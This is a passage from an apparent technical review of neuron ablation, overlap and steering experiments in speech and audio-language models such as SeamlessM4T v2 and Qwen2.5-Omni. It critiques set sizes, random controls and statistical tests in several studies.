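Ablating 5,000 neurons can be a small change or a drastic one, depending on where they are. In the decoder of SeamlessM4T v2, 5,000 neurons are about 1% of the total. Ablating them uniformly at random removes about 1% of every component, for example 10 of the 1,024 cross-attention keys in a layer and 83 of the 8,192 inner dimensions in a feed-forward network. If all 5,000 are cross-attention keys and values, as almost all the modality-selective neurons are, the ablation removes 10% of the decoder's cross-attention keys and values. If they are also all in only four layers, it removes 61% of the cross-attention keys and values in those layers.

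| Neurons overwritten | Uniform draw: share of every component | All in cross-attention keys and values: share of these | All in the keys and values of four layers: share of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 2,500 | 0.5% | 5% | 31% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 10% | 61% |

The share of a component's neurons removed is a better measure of the strength of an ablation than the number removed. If all key dimensions contributed equally and independently to the differences in attention scores between positions, removing 1% of them would leave 99.5% of the spread between scores, and removing 10% would leave 95%. Removing 61% would leave only 62%, which would flatten the attention in those layers regardless of what the overwritten neurons encode.

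The last column may overstate the dose in the January experiment, because the map that places text-selective neurons in four layers covers only the top 1,000, and larger sets may spread across more layers. The other columns may understate it, because Nakai and colleagues may have taken *k* neurons from each end of the ranking, which would double the doses for a given *k*. At *k* = 5,000, that would make 10,000 neurons, too many to fit in four layers, which have only 8,192 cross-attention keys and values in total.

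With equal counts, the random control gets too small a dose in cross-attention, and drawing more random neurons would not fix the problem either. A uniform draw would need 10,000 neurons to remove 2% of the keys and values, as 1,000 selected ones do. To match the 12% dose in four layers, it would need 60,000, which would also overwrite 12% of everything else in the decoder. Only matched random neurons avoid both problems, and the January experiment did not include any.

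### A sweep from 2 to 500,000 neurons

Lin and colleagues tested set size most thoroughly, zeroing neurons in three audio-language models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. Audio Flamingo 3 has a language model closely related to Qwen2.5-Omni's. DeSTA2.5-Audio is built on a frozen Llama 3.1 and also receives a written transcript whenever it detects speech. The four tasks were again emotion, animal sounds, gender and spoken language, each with 500 clips and multiple-choice questions.

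Lin and colleagues pooled the neurons for all of a task's labels, such as *angry* and *sad*. The number they zeroed, *N*, differs from *k* because keeping only neurons in the top *k* for both audio and text shrinks the set, while pooling enlarges it. They raised *k* in 14 steps from 25 to 256,000, which gave sets of between 2 and about 500,000 neurons. They chose the neurons on a fifth of the clips and measured accuracy on other clips.

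At every size, they measured accuracy on the task the neurons came from (the target) and mean accuracy on the other three tasks (the controls). The decline onset is the point where accuracy drops more than 10% below its starting value and stays that low. They count a result as selective if this onset comes earlier for the target than for the controls.

The table lists all 12 combinations. The last three columns show what a study would have found if it had tried only one size, assuming each onset is exact.

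| Task and model | Target onset | Control onset | At 5,000 | At 20,000 | At 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, Qwen2.5-Omni | 1,745 | 36,014 | target falls | target falls | both fall |
| Animal, DeSTA2.5-Audio | 5,973 | 5,973 | no decline | both fall | both fall |
| Animal, Audio Flamingo 3 | 984 | 123,275 | target falls | target falls | target falls |
| Emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni | 1,618 | 71,812 | target falls | target falls | both fall |
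| Emotion, DeSTA2.5-Audio | 10,336 | 26,763 | no decline | target falls | both fall |
| Emotion, Audio Flamingo 3 | 5,862 | 180,203 | no decline | target falls | target falls |
| Gender, Qwen2.5-Omni | 1,255 | 264,115 | target falls | target falls | target falls |
| Gender, DeSTA2.5-Audio | 317 | 93,948 | target falls | target falls | both fall |
| Gender, Audio Flamingo 3 | 74,073 | 251,664 | no decline | no decline | target falls |
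| Language, Qwen2.5-Omni | 3,817 | 107,461 | target falls | target falls | target falls |
| Language, DeSTA2.5-Audio | 5,430 | 5,430 | no decline | both fall | both fall |
| Language, Audio Flamingo 3 | 19,538 | 102,782 | no decline | target falls | target falls |

Ten of the 12 combinations are selective. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the target tasks declined once 0.24% to 0.72% of the feed-forward neurons were set to zero, while the controls did not decline until 7% to 50% were. Random sets of neurons did comparable damage only when they were much larger, so the early declines depend on which neurons are set to zero.

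Lin and colleagues also zeroed equally large sets of the neurons most specific to audio, and found about the same damage. This is surprising because between 37% and 74% of the neurons in their own sets were less specific to audio than every neuron in the audio-specific sets. For sets of a given size, the neurons' specificity to audio is evidently a poor guide to how much damage zeroing them will do.

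In DeSTA2.5-Audio, ablation wasn't selective for animal sounds or language at any set size. The model could still get the language from the transcript after ablation, since at least 83% of the transcripts match the spoken language. The transcript can't explain the result for animal sounds, because 94% of those clips get an empty one. Lin and colleagues suggest that the frozen language model or its different family may matter, but three models aren't enough to tell.

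### How firm are the onsets?

To see whether the results depended on particular questions, Lin and colleagues resampled the test questions 2,000 times. Nine of the ten selective results stayed selective in at least 90% of the resamples. The exception was gender in Audio Flamingo 3, which stayed selective in only 39%.

This may be because the model started close to guessing on that task, so random fluctuation could move the onset a long way. At the onset, accuracy had dropped by 6.2 percentage points. Since that was more than a tenth of the starting accuracy, the model must have started below 62%, and guessing would score 50% if the questions offered only *female* and *male*.

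Some of the other intervals look more precise than they are. For language in Audio Flamingo 3, the 95% interval for the target onset runs from 19,538 to 19,538 because nearly every resample gave the same one of the 14 sizes. The decline could have begun anywhere between that size and the next smaller one.

The conclusion also depends on the 10% threshold. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition lost 8.7%, 13.0% and 18.6% of its accuracy at *k* = 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. The decline is gradual, so the onset of 1,618 neurons is only the point where the loss reaches 10%. Over the same range, the control tasks lost between 3.7% and 7.4%. With a 5% threshold, the controls might have reached their onset in that range, and the gap between the onsets could have been far smaller than the 44-fold gap in the table.

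Averaging the three controls can also hide damage to one of them. If all three start at the same accuracy, one can lose nearly 30% of its accuracy while the other two don't change, and the mean will still be above the threshold. The selective results are good evidence that the target task degrades first, but weaker evidence that every other ability is intact until the control onset.

### One size, different answers

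Zeroing only 5,000 neurons would have revealed six selective combinations, zeroing 20,000 would have revealed nine, and zeroing 100,000 would have revealed six, only three of which were also selective at 5,000. No single size would have revealed all ten, because the controls for emotion in DeSTA2.5-Audio had fallen by the time 26,763 neurons were zeroed, while the target for gender in Audio Flamingo 3 did not fall until 74,073 were zeroed.

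Ablating too few neurons leads to a different mistake from ablating too many. At 1,000 neurons, ten combinations would show no decline, and a researcher might conclude that the models can do without these neurons. At 300,000, performance would fall on all 12 targets and all 12 controls, and the researcher might conclude that the neurons support everything. For language in DeSTA2.5-Audio, the conclusion would change from the first to the second between 5,000 and 6,000 neurons, without the effect ever being selective.

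A value of *k* that works well for one purpose can fail for another. Lin and colleagues separately looked for the *k* that gave the greatest overlap between audio and text neurons, and it was 100 or 200 in every combination. For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni it was 100, where the two lists shared about 30 neurons per emotion. Across all five emotions, that is at most about 150 neurons, less than a tenth of the decline onset. A study that fixed *k* at 100 and ablated the shared neurons would probably have found a clear overlap but no effect from ablating them.

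### Larger sets do more damage and are less selective

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, zeroing 1% of the feed-forward neurons had little effect, while zeroing 5% made performance nearly collapse. They chose 2% as a compromise and used it for the results described earlier. Had they zeroed only 1%, their results would have suggested that modality-specific neurons hardly matter.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, by contrast, Lin and colleagues found no drop in performance on unrelated tasks when they ablated sets containing fewer than 7% of the feed-forward neurons. The models and tests differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But the difference fits the earlier suspicion that Huang and colleagues' masks included neurons that every task needs.

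In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) tested how the number of zeroed neurons affects recognition of single emotions. They used Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio with three collections of emotional speech. They zeroed the neurons selected for one emotion, say anger, and compared accuracy on angry clips with accuracy on the others. Zeroing more neurons worsened recognition of the chosen emotion, but also of the others. They settled on 0.5% of the neurons, or about 2,650 in Qwen2.5-Omni.

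At that size, masking the neurons picked by the two best ranking methods lowered accuracy on the chosen emotion by 12 to 15 percentage points and changed average accuracy on the others by no more than 2 points. Five random masks had almost no effect. The small change for the other emotions makes the masking look a little more selective than it is, because the models had to pick one of five answers. A model that stops answering "anger" will correctly label some sad clips it used to call angry, which can offset real damage to its recognition of sadness. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on the other emotions rose by 1.75 points on average with one of the two rankings.

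The same study shows that the effect of zeroing a given percentage of neurons depends on the ranking and the model. Zhao and colleagues also ranked neurons by how often they were active. In Audio Flamingo 3, zeroing the top 0.5% lowered accuracy by about 35 points on both the chosen emotion and the others, from about 54% to 19%, which is roughly chance for five options. In Kimi-Audio, zeroing the same percentage with the same ranking method changed accuracy by less than one point.

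### The same pattern in a text-only model

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a method closer to that of the SeamlessM4T studies, because it also ranked neurons by average precision. It looked for neurons that respond to a relation, meaning a type of fact, such as who runs a company or which constellation a star belongs to. The study used Llama-2 7B, a text-only model. For each of 12 relations, it varied the number of feed-forward neurons set to zero from 10 to 50,000 and tested the model on 50 new facts.

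When one relation's neurons were set to zero, accuracy on the other relations generally stayed stable until 3,000 or 10,000 neurons were zeroed. Accuracy on the relation itself could drop much sooner. Zeroing only 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, but accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 were zeroed. Liu and colleagues suspect that relations with few possible answers depend on fewer neurons. Zeroing the top 50,000 neurons for company headquarters brought accuracy on all 12 relations close to zero.

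Liu and colleagues also tested how the effects of zeroing different groups of neurons combine. Across the 12 relations, the model answered 103 questions correctly with the top 1,000 neurons set to zero but incorrectly with the top 3,000 set to zero. When they zeroed only the additional 2,000 neurons, the model failed on just 25 of these questions. Most of the 103 failures therefore occurred only when both groups were zeroed.

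The slope of a damage curve doesn't show how important the newly added neurons are. If a model has two routes to an answer, ablating either one alone may not reduce performance, and the curve will drop only when the ablated set is large enough to include parts of both. For modality-selective keys and values, a flat curve at small set sizes could mean that the decoder doesn't use the difference between speech and text, or that it has many spare copies of that information.

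Zhao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all justify their main set size by pointing to results at several sizes. This is a sensible way to find a size that works, but it can exaggerate the effect, because measurements vary by chance and choosing the size with the best contrast partly selects for lucky results. The risk is smaller for Zhao and colleagues than for the other two, because they illustrated the trade-off with one model and one dataset and then used 0.5% for all three models and all three datasets.

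Lin and colleagues had a similar problem with their steering experiments. They used the damage curves on the test questions to choose how many neurons to use for each label, because some labels had as few as eight validation clips. They point out that this choice was based on accuracy after ablation, while the steering test measured something else, so it did not directly favour the steering result.

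### How *k* affects overlap

Overlap studies also depend on *k*, although they ablate nothing. If two lists each contain *k* neurons drawn at random from *n*, they will share

k² / n

neurons on average. Two random lists of 1,000 from the SeamlessM4T decoder share about 2, and two random lists of 5,000 share about 51. The shared *fraction* of each list, k/n, grows in proportion to *k* and reaches 100% when both lists contain every neuron.

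In a small model, two lists of neurons can overlap considerably by chance. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared lists of 100 neurons chosen from the 768 dimensions of multilingual BERT, a text encoder. Two random lists of that size would share about 13 neurons, so an overlap of 13 would not be evidence that the lists are related. The lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70, which is well above chance.

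The formula assumes that the lists come from the whole decoder. Two random lists of 1,000 neurons share about 20 if both lie in the cross-attention keys and values, and about 122 if both lie in the keys and values of the same four layers. An overlap of 12% could then arise just because the two lists are concentrated in the same components. A chance level based on matched random sets accounts for this.

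In the later version of their study, Nakai and colleagues also measure the same-language share. They compare the speech list for each of five languages with the text list for each of the five, which gives 25 overlaps. The same-language share is the fraction of the total overlap that comes from pairs in the same language, such as German speech and German text. When *k* reaches the size of the decoder, all 25 overlaps are identical, so the share must be 5/25, or one fifth.

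To see how quickly this happens, suppose each language has 1,000 neurons of its own that come first in both its speech list and its text list, and the rest of each list is random.

| *k* | Overlap, same language | Overlap, different languages | Same-language share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1,165 | 201 | 59% |
| 50,000 | 5,895 | 5,085 | 22% |
| 491,520 | 491,520 | 491,520 | 20% |

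Every row includes the 1,000 shared neurons per language, but at *k* = 50,000 they barely affect the measure. A falling share therefore doesn't show that speech and text have less in common. Subtracting the overlap expected by chance would remove most of this effect, and the later version corrects its main same-language figures for chance.

In the later version, Nakai and colleagues also checked whether their results depend on *k*. In SeamlessM4T v2, the same-language share was highest at the first decoding step for every *k* they tried. It was lower at step 6 and partly recovered by step 11, except at *k* = 100. In Qwen2-Audio, the share varied much less between steps.

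This is a fair test of the ranking of the steps, because at a given *k* chance affects every step equally. The exception at *k* = 100 isn't very worrying, since when two lists of 100 share only a few per cent of their neurons, a difference of one or two neurons can change the ranking. But the test only shows that the pattern of overlap is stable. Nakai and colleagues infer that early decoding *relies* on a small group of neurons shared by speech and text, and that can't be established without an ablation, whatever the value of *k*.

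The best way to rank neurons can depend on *k* too. Antverg and Belinkov gave a simple classifier only the top-ranked neurons and measured how well it could identify grammatical properties. A ranking based on a Gaussian model worked better for small sets of neurons, while one based on the weights of a linear classifier worked better for large sets.

### Reporting the number of neurons

For modality-selective neurons in SeamlessM4T v2, the most useful result would be a full damage curve for speech translation and another for text translation. Doubling the number of ablated neurons, *k*, from 32 up to 32,768 would give 11 sizes. If taken from the cross-attention keys and values, the largest set would remove two-thirds of them, which should be enough to make both tasks fail. If one task degrades well before the other at several neighbouring sizes, the conclusion won't depend on a lucky choice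 of *k*. Reporting where each curve crosses 5%, 10% and 20% would also show how much the conclusion depends on the threshold.

Each ablation size should be reported with the share of each component it removes, both overall and in the layer it affects most. Readers could then tell whether 5,000 neurons meant a share of 1%, 10% or 61%. Reporting these shares would also make results easier to compare with those from Qwen2-Audio, where 1% of the feed-forward neurons and 1% of all neurons are different sets.

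If researchers want to report a headline figure for a single number of neurons, they should choose that number on data they don't use for the final result. With five languages, they could pick the number that works best for German and report the damage for Spanish, French, Mandarin and Japanese. The German result would probably look better than the others, and the difference would give an idea of how much the choice had inflated it.

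The random control needs several random sets of neurons at every size. Zhao and colleagues used five and Liu and colleagues used ten. With five sets, the selected neurons would do more damage than every random set one time in six by luck alone. It takes 19 random sets to bring that down to one in 20, unless the researchers can combine results from several languages or labels.

A single random draw also becomes less reliable as the sets grow. Suppose the decoder has five neurons that it can't work without, like the ones in LLaVA. A random set of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including at least one of them, but a set of 32,768 has a 29% chance. Some draws of that size would make the model collapse and others wouldn't. Their average would match neither outcome, so a plot should show every draw.

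## Do neurons found with speech also act on text?

If a decoder uses the same neurons for German speech and German text, intervening on neurons found with speech alone should also change what the model does with text. Nakai and colleagues test this on SeamlessM4T v2 and Qwen2-Audio in the later version of their study. They rank neurons by language, once with spoken input and once with written input, and compare the two sets.

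### Representation neurons and control neurons

Language-representation neurons come from the two translation tasks, where the output is always English.

Language-control neurons are found using speech recognition, where the output language changes with the input language. A neuron that makes the decoder write German will rank high, but so will one that only detects German speech. A high rank therefore doesn't show that a neuron controls the output language, and steering is needed to confirm that it does.

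Nakai and colleagues compare the representation neurons only by overlap, using the 1,000 with the highest average precision (AP) for each language. For the control neurons, they steer the top 1,000 and the bottom 1,000 together.

### SeamlessM4T shares fewer neurons than chance

Five languages give five speech lists (S) and five text lists (T). The cross-modal share is the part of a speech list that appears in at least one of the text lists:

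share = average over languages *i* of |Sᵢ ∩ (T₁ ∪ … ∪ T₅)| / 1,000

The same calculation is also done from text to speech. The reported figure is the mean of the two results, 5–7% for SeamlessM4T and 45–47% for Qwen2-Audio.

In SeamlessM4T, random neurons from the same layers and components share 14–15%, at least twice as much as the selected neurons. Lists drawn at random from the whole decoder would share only about 1%, even with five text lists to match. A share of 14% would be expected if every list came from the same pool of about 34,000 neurons, so the selected neurons must sit in a small part of the decoder.

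It is harder to explain why the selected neurons fall below the baseline. The speech and text rankings may favour different neurons within the same components. This is more likely than the five text lists largely repeating one another, which would leave fewer distinct neurons to match. In a text-only model, Kojima and colleagues found that lists of 2,000 neurons for two different languages had at most 93 in common. Under either explanation, an overlap of 5–7% is not evidence of sharing. In Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, the selected neurons overlap about three times as much as random ones.

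### From 56.6% to 0.46

Whatever the total, it matters which lists the shared neurons come from. German speech neurons might turn up in the German text list or in the Japanese one. An earlier revision of the paper reported that 56.6% of the overlap at step 1 lay between lists for the same language. An even spread over the 25 pairs of lists would already give 20%. The latest revision corrects for this:

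score = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.566 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.46

A score of 0 means no preference for the same language, and 1 means all the overlap is within the same language. The paper gives similar scores for pairs within a group (German, Spanish and French, or Mandarin and Japanese) and for pairs across the two groups. Reversing the correction gives the percentages in this table.

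| Neurons compared | Cross-modal share | Same language | Same group | Across groups | Same-language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over all pairs | – | 20% | 32% | 48% | 0 |
| SeamlessM4T, selected, step 1 | 5% | 57% | 20% | 23% | 0.46 |
| SeamlessM4T, selected, step 6 | 7% | 34% | 45% | 20% | 0.18 |
| SeamlessM4T, selected, step 11 | 7% | 37% | 43% | 20% | 0.21 |
| SeamlessM4T, random, step 1 | 14% | 22% | 32% | 46% | 0.03 |
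| SeamlessM4T, mid-ranked, step 1 | 5% | 85% | 6% | 9% | 0.81 |
| SeamlessM4T, mid-ranked, step 6 | 1% | 22% | 25% | 53% | 0.03 |
| Qwen2-Audio, selected, all steps | 45–47% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The latest revision describes the drop from 0.46 to 0.18 as a shift towards related languages, which fits the counts better than the earlier revision's description of it as a move towards modality-specific processing. At step 1, a speech list of 1,000 neurons shares about 50 with the text lists, and about 28 of those are in the list for its own language. At step 6 it shares about 70, with about 24 in its own language's list, and at step 11 it again shares about 70, with about 26 in that list. (These figures are rough because the published shares are rounded and a neuron can be in several text lists.) So German speech and German text have nearly as many neurons in common at step 11 as at step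 1. The main change is that by step 11 German speech also overlaps with French and Spanish text.

Qwen2-Audio's pattern is almost too clean, with no overlap between different languages at any step. The model may have one compact set of neurons per language, which it uses for both speech and text. However, a fixed cue, such as a written instruction that names the source language, would produce the same pattern. Repeating the recordings with an instruction that names no language would rule this out.

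### The permutation test

Nakai and colleagues test the same-language preference with an exact permutation test. They relabel the five text lists in all 5! = 120 possible orders and count how many labellings produce at least as much same-language overlap as the true one. The count includes the true labelling, so the smallest possible *p* is 1/120, or 0.0083.

SeamlessM4T reaches that minimum at step 1. At steps 6 and 11, *p* is 0.0417, so four other labellings scored at least as well as the true one. Swapping French with Spanish makes little difference when related languages overlap this much. Qwen2-Audio reaches the minimum at all three steps.

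Testing several steps makes a false positive more likely, so the paper applies a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each *p* by the number of tests. For three tests, 0.0083 becomes 0.025 and 0.0417 becomes 0.125. Only step 1 remains significant in SeamlessM4T, while all three steps do in Qwen2-Audio. With only five languages, even a perfect result has a *p* of 0.0083, which six tests would raise to 0.05. The later steps in SeamlessM4T are therefore inconclusive, and adding two or three languages would help more than adding sentences.

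The test also helps explain the oddest number in the table. Mid-ranked neurons barely distinguish languages, yet their same-language score at step 1 is 0.81, well above the selected neurons' 0.46. The paper mentions a strong same-language pattern that comes from outliers in Chinese and is not significant (*p* = 0.11). It attributes this pattern to the random neurons, but their score at step 1 is only 0.03, so the remark almost certainly refers to the mid-ranked ones. The *p*-value fits a pattern that depends on one language. Of the 120 labellings, 24 leave Chinese paired with itself, and about half of those would match or beat the true labelling by chance, which gives a *p* of about 0.1.

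Ties in AP might explain the outliers. At step 1, the 7,168 neurons in the first decoder layer that the input hasn't yet reached all have the same AP. If the mid-ranked neurons for both Chinese speech and Chinese text are among them, the sorting program may pick the same neurons for both lists. By step 6, the English words differ between examples, and both the ties and the high score disappear. This is a guess, but listing the layer of each mid-ranked neuron would confirm or refute it. Until then, the score of 0.46 should be reported with the permutation test, because a high score alone can come from neurons that have little to do with language.

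Outside the top of the ranking, speech and text in the same language hardly match. One revision correlates the AP scores of all the decoder's neurons between speech and text. Same-language pairs account for 22.9%, 20.1% and 20.9% of the total correlation at steps 1, 6 and 11, close to the 20% that an even spread would give. The correlations do group the European languages together and the East Asian ones together.

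### Turning German into Chinese

To steer the output language, Nakai and colleagues take the 2,000 control neurons found for a target language using speech recognition, about 0.4% of the decoder, and set them to median values while the model processes another language. With Chinese as the target, German speech should produce Chinese text. They then apply the same intervention to text repetition, where the model would normally copy a German sentence. If the neurons also control the output language for written input, the model should output Chinese here too.

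Kojima and colleagues had already used neurons to change a model's output language in a text-only experiment. They told Llama-2 to translate an English sentence about Machu Picchu into a "target language" without naming one. The model copied the English, but it wrote a German, French or Japanese version when they set the activations of that language's neurons.

The main measure for SeamlessM4T is the control rate, the percentage of output tokens in the target script. It can only distinguish Latin letters from Chinese and Japanese characters, which limits the test to eight language pairs. The effect ratio is the control rate in text repetition divided by the control rate in speech recognition. The second measure is the probability that the output is in the target language, as estimated by the language classifier fastText. The table shows the results for neurons from step 11.

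| Change of language | Target script, recognition | Target script, repetition | Effect ratio | fastText, recognition | fastText, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to Chinese | 85.8% | 31.7% | 0.37 | 73.3% | 11.0% |
| German to Japanese | 83.3% | 22.9% | 0.27 | 70.9% | 11.9% |
| French to Chinese | 89.5% | 50.9% | 0.57 | 58.2% | 29.6% |
| French to Japanese | 86.8% | 26.0% | 0.30 | 39.8% | 12.4% |
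| Japanese to German | 95.4% | 77.1% | 0.81 | 72.9% | 54.3% |
| Japanese to French | 43.8% | 24.0% | 0.55 | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Chinese to German | 95.6% | 59.0% | 0.62 | 74.7% | 38.5% |
| Chinese to French | 71.6% | 31.2% | 0.44 | 54.4% | 15.8% |

The neurons clearly affect written input, even though they were found using only speech. Setting mid-ranked neurons from step 11 instead leaves the fastText probability of the target language at 0.6% or less in every case, so overwriting 2,000 neurons doesn't switch the language by itself. This is a weak baseline, though, because mid-ranked neurons have similar medians in all languages, and overwriting them hardly changes their values.

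Control neurons from step 1 have almost no effect. Nakai and colleagues suspect that these neurons reflect the language tag at the start of the output. If the ranking averages all positions up to the chosen step, as in the latest revision, neurons from step 11 are also the closest to those that whole-sentence recording would pick. Their success is then not evidence that step-by-step recording works better than the older whole-sentence method. A direct comparison would be easy to run.

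### Does transfer get stronger at later steps?

The mean effect ratio rises from 0.36 at step 6 to 0.49 at step 11, and Nakai and colleagues conclude that control depends less on modality as the output gets longer. With fastText probabilities, the mean ratio is lower but also rises, from about 0.28 to 0.39.

The ratio of repetition to recognition may have risen simply because recognition was already close to 100%. From step 5 to step 11, the control rate for Japanese to German goes from 86.7% to 95.4% in recognition and from 54.5% to 77.1% in repetition. With so little room for recognition to improve, any stronger intervention would raise the ratio.

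The odds of a target-script token, meaning its share divided by the share of all other tokens, don't have this ceiling. Across the eight pairs, these odds are on average about eight times as high in recognition as in repetition at step 5, and about nine times as high at step 11. Neurons from later steps steer both tasks more strongly, but there is no sign that their effect on text catches up with their effect on speech.

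Separately, the paper's mean ratio of 0.31 at step 3 matches the average over all eight pairs, although three of them fall below its 10% minimum for the control rate in recognition and should have been excluded. One of the three is French to Japanese, where 2.4% divided by 2.5% gives a ratio of 0.97. Without the three pairs, the mean is 0.22.

A ratio below 1 doesn't measure how much processing speech and text share. Steering may affect text repetition less than speech recognition because the decoder can copy its text input. For future work, Nakai and colleagues propose translating the same English sentences into several languages, once from speech and once from text, which would make the two tasks more alike.

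### What the steered outputs look like

Nakai and colleagues also read their example outputs to confirm that the language had changed and not just the script. One example is a German sentence about how rarely people in developed countries complain about water quality or collapsing bridges. The steered transcript is in Chinese and keeps most of the meaning, although the verb for "hear" comes at the end, as in German. In text repetition, the sentence stays in German except for a few phrases, such as "water quality", that change to Chinese.

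Other outputs collapse into repetition. The transcript of a Japanese recording steered towards German began in Japanese and ended by repeating *gebet*. The output for a Chinese recording steered towards French started well with *onze heures vingt* ("eleven twenty"), then kept repeating a phrase about *protestants*, where the original had protesters. The outputs for the written versions of both sentences stayed mostly in the source language, with a few malformed or misplaced words.

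The control rate counts every repeated *gebet* as a success, so a collapsed transcript can score higher than a good one that contains a Japanese name. If collapse is more common in recognition than in repetition, as these examples suggest, it inflates the rate for speech and makes transfer to text look weaker than it is. The comparison would be fairer if it included only outputs that preserve the source's meaning.

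Experiments with text-only models give another reason for caution. In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied the same median method to chat models whose prompts already named the desired language. They report that it reduced wrong-language answers by only 0.83% on average, but the changes in their main table average about 2.5 percentage points, and most of that comes from one model, BLOOMZ, on Japanese. For Llama-2 13B on Chinese news summaries, wrong-language answers rose from 18% to 31%.

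Steering also changed the content of the answers. In the three models examined closely on Japanese questions, between 33% and 38% of answers became noticeably closer to or further from the reference in meaning. Steering usually made words in the target language more probable, but often not enough to make them the top choice. In SeamlessM4T, too, if a Chinese word rises from nearly impossible to second choice, the control rate does not change. Measuring the probability of the next word would therefore show transfer that counting words misses.

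### Qwen2-Audio shares more but steers less

Control neurons transfer less strongly and less consistently in Qwen2-Audio than in SeamlessM4T, even though speech and text share nearly half of Qwen2-Audio's representation neurons.

Steering from German or French towards Chinese works at every step, producing 22% to 37% Chinese characters in recognition and 14% to 29% in repetition. Steering towards Japanese works only with neurons from step 1, and the rate of Japanese characters stays below 1% at later steps. Random and mid-ranked neurons also produce rates below 1% in this direction, so the successes come from the selected neurons.

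In the other direction, the selected neurons are mostly no better than the baselines. When asked to repeat Japanese or Chinese text, Qwen2-Audio produces 17% to 47% Latin script even when the researchers set random or mid-ranked neurons. The model evidently wasn't copying the text reliably to begin with, so there was little reliable behavior to steer.

The effect ratio leads to a different conclusion from the control rate. At step 11, Qwen2-Audio's ratio is 0.95 for German to Chinese and 0.78 for French to Chinese, compared with 0.37 and 0.57 in SeamlessM4T. Where steering works at all in Qwen2-Audio, it affects text nearly as much as speech. But output in Chinese script counts as Chinese whatever its quality. In one example, the model transcribed a German recording about volunteering abroad as fluent, accurate Chinese, but produced only a short, unrelated Chinese phrase from the written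 version.

### Steering what a model hears with directions from text

Lin and colleagues test transfer in the opposite direction, from text to audio. They compare recordings with short English descriptions, so German speech is matched with a sentence such as "The speaker is speaking German" rather than with German text. Their neurons link a sound to the concept it represents, whereas the SeamlessM4T study links speech and text in the same language.

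They first test whether audio and text match label by label. For each task they build a grid with audio labels as rows and written labels as columns, and fill it in two ways. One uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two whole activation vectors point in the same direction. The other uses the Jaccard overlap of the top 100 or 200 neurons for each label, which is the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either. They then calculate how much of the variation in each grid comes from whether the labels match. The last column of the table is from the steering test described below.

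| Model | Task | Variation from matching labels, cosine | Variation from matching labels, neurons | Labels steered successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | animal | 8.7% | 70% | 4 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | emotion | 0.9% | 25% | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | gender | 0.2% | 76% | 2 of 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | language | 0.2% | 55% | 7 of 8 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | animal | 0.1% | 9% | 2 of 9 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | emotion | 1.6% | 52% | 4 of 5 |
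| DeSTA2.5-Audio | gender | 1.9% | 92% | 0 of 2 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | language | 0.1% | 10% | 1 of 8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | animal | 9.7% | 67% | 6 of 9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | emotion | 1.1% | 45% | 4 of 5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | gender | below 0.1% | 69% | 1 of 2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | language | 0.4% | 59% | 6 of 8 |

Matching labels matter far more in the neuron grids. A permutation test like the one for SeamlessM4T shows a significant preference for matching labels in all nine combinations it can test. It can't test gender because two labels allow only two orders, so *p* can't go below 0.5.

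The neuron lists and cosine similarity give contrasting results partly because they use different inputs. The lists use distinctiveness scores, which subtract a neuron's average activation for the other labels, whereas the cosine figures use raw activations, where neurons that are active for everything dominate. Computing cosine similarity on the distinctiveness scores would show whether the neuron lists' advantage comes from looking at single neurons or from the subtraction.

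In Qwen2.5-Omni, a list of 100 emotion neurons found with audio and a list of 100 found with text share about 30 neurons if both lists are for the same emotion and about 20 if they are for different emotions. Two random lists would share almost none, so most of the overlap is not specific to a particular emotion.

Lin and colleagues compute the steering direction from text alone. To push the model towards answering "happy" on a sad recording, they take the shared "happy" neurons and subtract their average activations on descriptions of sadness from those on descriptions of happiness. They multiply the difference by a strength between 0.5 and 5 and add it to the same neurons' activations while the model processes the recording. They then measure how often the model answers "happy", and repeat the test with five random sets of neurons.

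The shared neurons significantly outperformed the random sets for 42 of 72 labels, though about two of these could be false positives at the threshold used. Of the 24 labels tested in each model, they succeeded on 18 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and seven in DeSTA2.5-Audio. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, steering worked for only one of the eight spoken languages, perhaps because the model's transcript still indicates the true language.

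Steering can work even when the audio contains no evidence for the answer. Given silence, Qwen2.5-Omni normally answers "happy" 20% of the time. Steering the shared neurons raised this to 100%, while the best random set of neurons reached 45%. At the greatest steering strength, some answers named none of the options, and this happened more often with the shared neurons than with random ones. These answers count as failures, so they lower the measured effect of steering.

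Steering at every position might push the model directly towards the word "happy" as it chooses its answer. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the emotion test in Qwen2.5-Omni with changes only at the audio positions. The advantage over random neurons shrank to 54–82% of its former size, but the shared neurons still ranked above all five random sets for every emotion. This version of the experiment is more convincing because the change could reach the answer only through attention, as information from real audio does.

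Transfer from text to speech doesn't have to go through single neurons. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026) describes a method for improving spoken reasoning that works on whole hidden vectors. The method runs the model on written problems with and without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, averages the difference between the hidden vectors, and applies the resulting direction to spoken problems. If this works, it is evidence that speech and text share a direction, but thousands of neurons could each contribute a small part of that direction.

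### What transfer adds to overlap

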